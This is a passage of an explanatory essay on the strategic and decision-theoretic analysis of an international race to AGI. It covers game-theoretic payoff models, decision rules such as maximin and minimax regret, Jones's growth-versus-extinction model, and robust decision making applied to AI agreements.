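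The RAND model keeps p constant, but p presumably falls as countries get closer to AGI, because AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round. If p falls far enough, restraint could break down near the end, when it matters most. A fixed deadline would be worse. If both countries in a prisoner's dilemma knew which round was the last, they would race in that round because no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

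### The argument that racing benefits nobody

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that many supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They then turn it into a coordination game by changing the payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters to their argument.

| | Starting point | Add the risks of a race | Doubt the prize | Add the gains from cooperation |
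|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing against a cautious rival** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both cautious** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Both racing** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Caution against a racing rival** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff for mutual racing drops from 2 to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety work. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaces it. Some dangers also need political solutions, such as an agreement that discourages the loser of the race from starting a war, and legislation and diplomacy are hard to speed up. These are good reasons to dislike a race, but they don't change anyone's best choice. Racing alone still beats joint caution, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

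Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. If AI capability rose in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep. In 2025, AI companies' security was too weak to stop a determined government from stealing their models, and a country facing defeat might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

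Racing alone is now no better than joint caution, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these payoffs a country never does worse by racing than by being cautious, and it does better if its rival races, so a government unsure what its rival would do would still race.

The coordination game appears only when the payoff for joint caution rises from 3 to 5. The reason given for the increase is that cooperation, perhaps supported by deterrence, can reduce the dangers further. This is the weakest part of the argument, because countries get most of those benefits by agreeing on safety standards and checking on each other, and two countries that merely refrain from racing have done neither. The payoff of 5 already includes some of the benefits that the countries would still have to secure through negotiation.

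The payoffs may understate the case for caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score mutual racing at 1 and holding back while a rival races at 0, but they acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff for mutual racing could fall below 0, in which case a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists.

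They argue instead that a country influences what its rival does. A country that races may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible, and so start the race it feared. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and many companies still published their models openly. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

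This is their best argument. In the RAND example with c = 20, a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure its rival will too, and its own racing could bring that confidence below 60%. The argument is much weaker when c is 8 and the countries choose only once, because then each will race whatever it believes about the other.

### A selfish reason for a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead a state to stop racing to superintelligence. In their model, a state can only race or pause, whereas earlier models let developers choose any level of safety. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has no chance of causing one.

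They use a logistic contest function to turn a gap in capability into a chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is the amount of uncertainty. If Δ is zero, each state has a 50% chance. If σ is small, even a slight advantage makes victory nearly certain, and if σ is large, luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their equations, so it works as uncertainty about who wins.

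Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's capability. If the two states are otherwise equal, racing raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2. Greater uncertainty makes racing less tempting because the extra speed is less likely to decide the result.

To find the conditions for a pause, let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C (a different C from the one in the RAND model). This is the case in which the winner takes everything. For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds:

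| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A mutual pause is an equilibrium if C is above** | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **A state should pause even against a racer if C is above** | 8.9 | 2.2 |

In the column for σ = 0.1, both states race if C is below 1.6, play a coordination game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause without needing to trust each other if it is above 8.9. Someone who thinks a catastrophe means extinction would probably put C well above 1.6, since a C of 1.6 means only that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above defeat. A smaller prize for winning lowers these thresholds.

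Pausing can make sense even against a racer because the cautious state still wins 18% of the time, and no catastrophe occurs when it does. This lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. That small reduction separates this model from RAND's, where pausing against a racer would not lower the chance at all.

If one state is ahead, the two states may prefer different strategies. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause even against a racer once C is above about 1.4, but the follower should race against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses, the follower races, and the leader still wins 62% of the time. This would be an uncomfortable result for the United States, because its lead means it gives up less by being cautious than China does.

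The paper had not been peer reviewed. Its "moratorium" is also closer to extremely careful development than to a ban, because two states that pause in the model still produce a superintelligence, and it is always safe. Under a real moratorium, neither state would get the benefits of superintelligence, and both might face the same danger when it ended.

Roussel and colleagues also suggest that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people think, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite an open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. But their model depends on how afraid the decision-makers are, and Trump has dismissed such warnings.

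### The case for racing when the danger is great

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives supporters of racing their strongest formal argument, and it doesn't require them to deny the danger. A catastrophe would hit both countries, whichever of them caused it. A country that expects its rival to deploy AGI therefore faces that catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two options. The same happens in the RAND example, where racing beats caution by 12 against a rival that races, whatever the value of c.

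Tan treats the race as already under way, so the rival accelerates by default and nobody can influence that. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. With B = 0 in the RAND example, extra speed is worth 20 instead of 12, so the danger has to be greater before restraint becomes possible.

On these assumptions, greater danger expands what Tan calls the "suicide region", the cases in which countries rationally deploy AGI although they expect it to do more harm than good, without slowing the race. Smaller disasters would not work as warnings either, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that states care more about relative capability than absolute safety. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger of losing control comes later, so competition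 pushes safety work towards the bare minimum.

The case for racing is even stronger if the two sides judge the danger differently. Suppose the United States thinks c is 20 and China thinks it is 8. If they choose only once, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States will do better to race as well (a payoff of 50 rather than 38). Verification would not help, because China would have no reason to hide what it was doing. To prevent a race, the United States would have to persuade China that the danger was greater or change what China stood to gain.

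This reasoning is sound if the rival will race and caution adds no safety against it. Both are factual claims, and Gan's simulation and the moratorium model each give reasons to doubt the second. Tan also suggests two ways to weaken the incentive to race. Countries could share the prize, so that coming second was worth more, or the racer could face a private penalty, which wouldn't cancel out because its rival would not share it. In the RAND example, any private penalty above 12 would make caution dominant even at c = 8. The product liability that Sacks mentioned is a penalty of this kind for companies, but no court could impose one on the United States or China.

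### Questions that identify the game

Nobody can measure c precisely, and an analyst would have to try many values. Five questions narrow down the game:

1. Would both sides be better off if both were cautious than if both raced? If not, there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example, known as Deadlock, in which each player earns 2 per round if both race and 1 if both are careful. Over the whole race, careful players earn 59 each. Racers earn 68 each but may lose everything, so mutual caution becomes better once the chance of losing everything is above about 13%. Someone who expects AI to be nearly harmless and its benefits to be large is describing Deadlock.

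2. If the rival held back, would racing gain more than it risked? To answer this, compare the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first, with the added danger. If racing gains more, the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, and an agreement will need penalties as well as promises.

3. If the rival raced, would holding back reduce the danger enough to make up for the lost chance of winning? If it would, a country should hold back even against a racer. If not, it should hold back only when it has good reason to expect the same from its rival.

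4. Would the rival give the same answers? An American official should work through the payoffs as Chinese leaders see them, including what they think the United States would do with a victory. If they see a prisoner's dilemma, American confidence that it is a coordination game will not stop them from racing.

5. Could each side detect cheating and respond before the cheat won? If so, restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, even a sincere agreement may collapse as AGI gets close.

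## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

A government may know which game it is in but not how likely fast AI development is to be dangerous, or how likely its rival is to slow down. Its advisers may disagree about these two probabilities even if they agree on every payoff. A decision rule is a method for choosing despite this uncertainty, and different rules can lead to opposite choices from the same payoffs.

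The table below uses invented payoffs for a government that can race, pace or pause.

| | AI is safe, rival races | Fast AI is dangerous | AI is safe, rival also slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Pace** | 65 | 20 | 85 |
| **Pause** | 25 | 60 | 50 |

Racing scores 100 whenever AI is safe, because the country gets the benefits early and keeps its lead, but it scores 0 if fast AI is dangerous. Pausing does best if fast AI is dangerous and worst if AI is safe and the rival continues.

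### Four rules and three answers

The expected value rule is to choose the option with the highest average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Someone with no idea which of the three states is most likely might give each a probability of one third, following what economists call the principle of insufficient reason. Racing then has an expected value of 66.7, pacing 56.7 and pausing 45.

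Maximin uses no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 0 for racing, 20 for pacing and 25 for pausing, so under maximin the government should pause.

Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state. For example, if fast AI turns out to be dangerous, pausing has the best payoff, 60, and racing has a payoff of 0, so a government that raced has a regret of 60.

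| | AI is safe, rival races | Fast AI is dangerous | AI is safe, rival also slows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Pace** | 35 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| **Pause** | 75 | 0 | 50 | 75 |

Pacing has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule favours it. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the rule in the early 1950s from the work of Abraham Wald, who had applied the same idea to the payoffs themselves, which amounts to maximin. Savage still calls the shortfall "loss" in the later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word and wrongly suggested that the decision-maker must eventually find out about the mistake.

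In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that puts a fixed weight w on each option's best outcome and the remaining weight, 1 − w, on its worst. Racing scores 100w, pacing 20 + 65w and pausing 25 + 35w. Pausing is best if w is below 1/6, pacing if w is between 1/6 and 4/7, and racing if w is above 4/7. When w is 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

The weight w measures optimism, and a government cannot determine from evidence about AI how optimistic to be. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes variants in which the weights depend on how good the best case is and how bad the worst is, but someone still has to choose the formula. The rule also ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. Pacing's score would not change if its payoff of 65 fell to 21.

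### When pacing has the highest expected value

Pacing wins under minimax regret, but it is surprisingly hard to justify by expected value. Let p be the probability that fast AI is dangerous, and split the rest evenly between the two safe states. The expected values are then:

- Race: 100 − 100p
- Pace: 75 − 55p
- Pause: 37.5 + 22.5p

Racing is best until p reaches about 51%, and pausing is best above that. Pacing is never best, because it beats racing only when p is above 56%, and pausing already beats pacing once p is above 48%.

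Now suppose that the rival will certainly slow down if AI is safe, which excludes the first column of the payoff table. Pacing scores 85 − 65p and pausing 50 + 10p, while racing scores the same as before. Pacing is now best if p is between 3/7 and 7/15, or roughly 43% and 47%, but only by a small margin. At 45%, pacing scores 55.75, racing 55 and pausing 54.5.

Pacing does better here because, when AI is safe, it scores 35 points less than racing if the rival races but only 15 less if the rival slows down. With these payoffs, pacing can have the highest expected value only if the rival is more than 6/7 (about 86%) likely to slow down when AI is safe. Racing scores 100 in a safe world whatever the rival does, so what matters is how the rival would respond to restraint. Defending pacing by its expected value in this table therefore requires good evidence that the rival would slow down too.

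That conclusion depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is. If racing in the dangerous state scores −100 instead of 0, pacing has the highest expected value whenever p is between about 17% and 48%, even with the safe states split evenly. Someone who thinks racing could end that badly can support pacing even without much confidence in the rival.

### What an expected value conceals

A single expected value can obscure a dispute over how bad a catastrophe would be. If one analyst reports an expected value of 67 for racing and another reports 33, they may agree about every probability and differ only over whether to score the catastrophe at 0 or −100.

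Assigning equal probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an analyst divides the dangerous state into three, for misuse, war and loss of control, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Three of the five states are now dangerous, so equal probabilities put the danger at 60%. Pausing becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 51 against 42 for pacing and 40 for racing, even though the analyst has no new evidence about AI. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers the principle of insufficient reason essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

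Defenders of expected value reply that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Savage thought that a rational person's choices reveal personal probabilities, and the economist Milton Friedman followed him in rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty. If the safe states in the invented table are equally likely, a government that prefers pausing to racing is acting as if the probability of danger were above 51%.

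Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, replies that one could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

He is right that an implied probability is not evidence, but it is still a useful check. An official who favours a pause but would be embarrassed to claim that fast AI is more likely than not to be dangerous should reconsider the payoffs or explain why expected value is the wrong rule.

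### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses expected value to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In the simpler of two models in the 2023 working paper, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

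δ × v ≤ 10%,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each.

If δ is 1%, society should keep using AI until v reaches 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption becomes worth less, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ.

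With γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, extra consumption loses value much faster. On a scale where life today is worth 6, doubling everyone's consumption would raise it to 6.5, and infinite consumption only to 7. In this case, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

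If δ is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever of these curvatures is right. The expected loss in the first year would be 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than the 10% gain. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the result shows how sensitive the decision is to δ and isn't a recommendation.

His second model has a single extinction risk at the moment when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

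| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless utility is close to logarithmic, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The best argument for moving fast may therefore be medical progress rather than economic growth.

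Giving more weight to the future does not necessarily make people more cautious. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

These percentages are not limits on how much risk to accept in a race. The second model compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A government that slows down may still get the benefits later, so it gives up less and should accept less risk to avoid the delay. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post that summarises and extends the model, originally gave the wrong optimal pauses because of a coding error. According to a correction in August 2025, pausing is best for some input values.

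Jones also leaves out rivals and spending on safety, though he took up safety spending in later work. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing, and would accept less risk. Poorer people might reasonably accept more risk than the average American, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

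### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is attractive when a mistake could be fatal. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated this in 2006 with a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and the second to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

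Gardiner recommended maximin only under certain conditions. As Sunstein recounts, he took three of them from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

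The invented table fails two of these tests. Pausing guarantees 25 but racing might bring 100, and few governments would ignore the difference. Pausing's worst outcome is also hardly better than pacing's, so a government that can't accept 20 will struggle to accept 25. Supporters of a pause could object that 25 is too low, because a pause only postpones most of AI's benefits. That is a good objection if the rival also stops, but if the rival carries on, the country may also lose its lead.

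Sunstein raises the opposite worry, that Gardiner's conditions make maximin trivial. If people give up almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, they should avoid it, and they don't need a special rule to reach that conclusion. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In an earlier essay, *Maximin*, he warned that strict rules can also prevent "miracles", meaning extraordinary gains that are as hard to predict as catastrophes.

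Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection where people have no idea of the probabilities, but accepts a version of it where they know the range. Suppose everyone agreed that fast AI had between a 0.02% and 0.05% chance of being dangerous. Maximin would still favour the pause, even though pausing would lose at least 50 points in almost every case.

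Savage also objected that, under maximin, evidence may never change a decision. For example, someone about to use a ladder may worry that it is defective. Buying a new ladder scores −1, while using the old one scores +1 if it is sound and −10 if the person falls. Under maximin, the owner must buy a new ladder however many tests the old one passes, because a defective ladder might pass them all.

A pause can have the same flaw. Suppose that racing and pausing are the only options, and the rival's own AI lowers pausing's payoff in the dangerous state from 60 to 20. Pausing is still the maximin choice, but now no safety test could justify ending it. Even a test that was right 99.9% of the time would occasionally clear a dangerous system, so relying on it would lower the expected payoff in the dangerous state to just below 20. Anyone who wants a pause to end when the evidence improves needs a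 rule other than maximin.

Maximin can also support racing. Some officials may think that permanent domination by a rival would be worse than an AI catastrophe. They might score pacing at −5 and pausing at −20 in the case where the rival races and AI is safe. Racing would then have the least bad worst outcome, at 0, so a cautious official would race. Maximin cannot settle which catastrophe is worse, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

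### How regret depends on the options

Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts missed opportunities as losses. For example, the owner of a ladder that might be unsafe would regret throwing it away if it were sound, so a good test can change the decision to keep or discard it.

The rule's best-known weakness is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the AI table also includes a joint programme in which the government shares all its research with its rival. Its payoffs are 10 if AI is safe and the rival races, 0 if fast AI is dangerous, and 150 if AI is safe and the rival slows. The joint programme has a maximum regret of 90, so the government rejects it. But the payoff of 150 raises pacing's regret when AI is safe and the rival slows from 15 to 65, while racing's maximum regret stays at 60. The rule now selects racing, although nothing about racing, pacing or the danger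 has changed.

Missing the joint programme can fairly be counted as a loss if the programme was possible, but this means the government must first decide which options are possible. Otherwise, an official who wanted to race could get that result by proposing something utopian.

Savage also allowed decision-makers to choose by lottery. If the government in the original table races with probability 5/9 and pauses otherwise, its largest expected regret is 33.3, lower than pacing's 40. No government should choose its AI strategy this way, but pacing is the best option under minimax regret only if lotteries are excluded.

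Savage didn't believe that minimax regret suited every decision either. In the 1950s, he imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person offered the bet should toss a coin to decide whether to take it, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. He found the rule more acceptable when the largest possible regret from the option it favored was small compared with the regrets that the alternatives risked. Pacing's largest regret of 40 is lower than the alternatives' 60 and 75, but not small compared with them. By the 1972 edition of his book, Savage had lost faith in the rule and listed it among statistical methods with poor foundations.

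One of his variations is closer to the AI dispute, because it applies to a group that agrees on the payoffs but not on the probabilities. Each member works out how far each option falls short of the one that member thinks best. The group then chooses the option whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest.

Suppose an optimistic adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that fast AI is dangerous, a pessimistic adviser thinks it is 80%, and both split the remaining probability evenly among the other possibilities. The pessimist expects to lose 35.5 points by racing, and the optimist expects to lose about 50 by pausing. With pacing, the optimist expects to lose 20.5 and the pessimist 24.5. They should therefore pace, because it avoids the larger losses, even though neither thinks it is the best strategy.

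Savage pointed out that this method is undemocratic, because one member with an extreme view counts as much as ninety-nine who disagree. Members may also lie about their probabilities to influence the result. An AI safety panel would have both problems, and someone would have to decide whose opinions were reasonable enough to include.

### The precautionary principle

In public debate, people who want to slow AI down are more likely to invoke the precautionary principle than any of these rules. It comes from environmental policy. Part of its appeal is that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, people have often ignored early warnings and suffered preventable harm.

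Under the weak form of the principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains the standard wording. This is a reply to anyone who wants proof of danger before doing anything, but it doesn't specify how much a government should do. A safety minimum, pacing and a pause could all satisfy it.

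The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Under this rule, a company would have to prove that its next model was safe before training it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. A government that applied it to every risk would have to reject both racing to develop AI and pausing, since racing could cause a catastrophe and a pause could let a less careful rival take the lead or delay treatments that would save lives.

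The usual reply is that precaution needs a threshold. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars on both sides agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to warrant precaution. Hopster also notes that Daniel Steel has defended the precautionary principle against the charge of incoherence. Steel's defence includes a consistency requirement, under which a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid.

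In the invented table, a principle that forbids any option with a possible payoff below 30 forbids all three, as Sunstein would expect. A threshold of 10 forbids only racing, while a threshold of 22 leaves only the pause. Steel's requirement therefore prevents paralysis, but the government still has to decide how much harm it can tolerate, and that decision largely determines which strategies are allowed.

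Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how likely that is. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, combined with the human right to life. They point to general agreement that the risk is above zero, but that alone is too low a bar, since almost any technology carries some tiny risk of disaster. Their stronger evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If their legal argument is right, states must address the danger, but they could still disagree about how fast to develop AI.

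Philosophers don't agree on what precaution requires either. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, counts maximin, minimax regret and some uses of the Hurwicz rule as forms of precaution. Yet in the invented table, maximin leads to a pause and minimax regret leads to pacing. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner and denies that any single rule or formula can capture precaution. People who appeal to the precautionary principle should therefore say which version they mean and which harms it covers.

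### Checking whether the rule matters

Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference, because every probability that people seriously defend leads to the same option. Sunstein recommends checking for this first when people can at least agree on a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it without waiting for a better estimate.

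With the original payoffs in the AI table, racing has the highest expected value whenever the chance that fast AI is dangerous is below about 43%, whatever the rival does. Pausing has the highest whenever the chance is above about 56%. Two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 35% would therefore both choose to race, even though one thinks the danger is seven times as likely. Advisers at 35% and 70% would disagree, because the first would race and the second would pause. Checking whether a disagreement changes the best strategy is also worthwhile for disputed payoffs. If the catastrophe were scored at −100, the first two advisers would disagree as well, because the one at 35% would want to pace. Robust decision making is based on repeating this check across many combinations of inputs.

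When the dispute does matter, a government may gain more from better evidence than from a better rule. Savage thought minimax regret was most useful when people could easily make an observation before deciding. Suppose a test could show whether fast AI was dangerous and was right 90% of the time in every state. A government that raced after a reassuring result and paused after a worrying one would have a maximum expected regret of 7.5, compared with 40 for pacing without a test. This benefit, known as option value, depends on getting the result before the decision becomes irreversible. A test that accurate may be hard to build, especially if AI systems keep getting harder to monitor as they become more capable.

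## Testing strategies against many possible futures

The invented table for racing, pacing and pausing had only three states of the world, so a reader could easily check by hand whether a dispute about probabilities changed the best option. A real decision about AI depends on many more unknowns. In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to run the same kind of check over hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, along with their definition of deep uncertainty. They wanted robust strategies, which perform acceptably across many plausible futures but may be best in none.

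A plan made for the most likely future can fail badly in a slightly different one. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). When COVID-19 came, the country had not prepared for a pandemic that people without symptoms could spread.

### The steps of the method

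The analyst begins by listing the available actions, the uncertainties that the decision-maker can't control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. A future is one set of values for the uncertainties together with one set of relationships. The analyst then has to:

1. Propose several strategies.
2. Run each one through many futures, recording its regret in each.
3. Find out what the futures in which it does badly have in common.
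4. Revise the strategy to deal with those futures, and run it again.
5. Compare the strategies that remain, and show the decision-makers what they would give up by choosing each.

Lempert (2019) describes testing strategies against many possible futures as a way to stress-test them rather than to make better predictions. His chapter, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, appears in the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Vincent Marchau and colleagues.

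*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), describes an early example from climate policy. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert studied when subsidies for energy-efficient technology would usefully add to a carbon tax. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together in a simulated economy, and gave each uncertain input a plausible range. There were too many combinations of input values to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and kept the others at their averages.

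The combined policy could outperform the tax alone if people had varied preferences and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how likely severe climate damage and these economic effects would have to be for each policy to be the better choice. The analysis could therefore start without agreement on probabilities, which mattered only at the end.

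In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 policies in 100 climate-economy models and found that the best policy depended heavily on the measure used. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that did best when every model had equal weight. Cutting emissions too slowly led to more regret than cutting them too fast, about four times as much on average for an error of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon. Assumptions about climate damage and about future population, growth and emissions accounted for most of this asymmetry.

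### How likely must a catastrophe be?

The RAND race game is simple enough to test by hand. Joint caution is stable (an equilibrium) if the shared loss from racing, c, is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is a cautious country's chance of beating a racing one and A − B is the value of coming first instead of second.

The cost c can be written as q × L, where q is the chance of catastrophe that racing adds and L is the loss if it happens. Joint caution is then stable if

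q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / L.

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. Suppose experts agree only that x is between 0.1 and 0.4, A − B between 20 and 100, and L between 100 and 10,000. The break-even chance could then be anywhere from 0.1 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.02% to 0.4 × 100 / 100 = 40%. An official who thinks racing adds a 1% chance of catastrophe can't tell from this range whether an agreement would hold.

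The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the others at x = 0.25, A − B = 60 and L = 1,000.

| Assumption | Range | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious country's chance of winning, x** | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2.4% to 0.6% |
| **Value of coming first, A − B** | 20 to 100 | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| **Loss from a catastrophe, L** | 100 to 10,000 | 15% to 0.15% |

The loss, L, changes the answer by a factor of 100, while the value of coming first changes it by a factor of 5 and x by a factor of 4. A decision-maker should therefore first ask what kind of catastrophe would become more likely through racing. An L of 100 might describe a disaster from which the world recovers, such as the botnet in Amodei's warning. Most people would set L closer to 10,000, or higher, for extinction.

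If everyone agrees that L is 10,000, the break-even chance is at most 0.4%. Anyone who thinks racing adds more danger than that doesn't need to study the size of the prize or how much speed helps. If L is only 100, the break-even chance could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, so both questions are worth studying. The rival's estimates also matter, because an agreement is stable only if both countries think q is high enough.

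L measures how much worse extinction is than defeat, which is partly a question of values, so research can't settle it completely. Part of the reason L matters most is its wide range. If experts could narrow that range to between 500 and 2,000, L would matter no more than x.

### Testing an agreement in 81 futures

This example applies the whole method to 81 futures, which are all the combinations of the low, middle and high values of x, A − B and L from above with q values of 0.3%, 3% and 30%. For each pair of q and L values, the table shows how many of the nine combinations of x and A − B make joint caution stable.

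| | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.3%** | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **q = 3%** | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| **q = 30%** | 8 | 9 | 9 |

An agreement to be cautious could hold in 53 futures, provided the countries trust each other, and would fail in 28. If both countries race, each is worse off than if both are cautious by q × L, the expected loss from racing. This loss is 3 points or less in 25 of the 28 futures where the agreement fails, so most of the failures do little harm.

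Each country loses 30 points in the other three failures, where the prize has its highest value and a cautious country has its lowest chance of winning it. An analyst who only counted failures might concentrate on the 25 with small losses and miss the more important three.

A revised strategy adds inspections, and each country promises to race if it catches the other cheating. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before a country catches the other cheating, the expected gain from cheating falls to a tenth of what it was. The agreement then fails in only 10 futures, and no failure loses more than 3 points. In this example, the inspections also lower each country's score by 2 points from the start, because they expose secrets and slow work.

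Inspections reduce the largest regret from 28 points to 2, but they raise the average loss from about 1.7 points to 2.1 if all 81 futures count equally. The method shows this tradeoff, but a government still has to decide whether protection against the worst case justifies a higher average loss.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

In their test case, global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues found that none of the fixed strategies they tried, such as Stay the Course and Crash Effort, was robust. They settled on Safety Valve, which depended on later events. They concluded that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives.

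An adaptive plan specifies what to watch, what reading will trigger a change, and what the change will be. The handbook covers two such approaches. Dynamic Adaptive Planning attaches warning signs to a basic plan, while Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways maps out sequences of policies and the points at which to switch between them.

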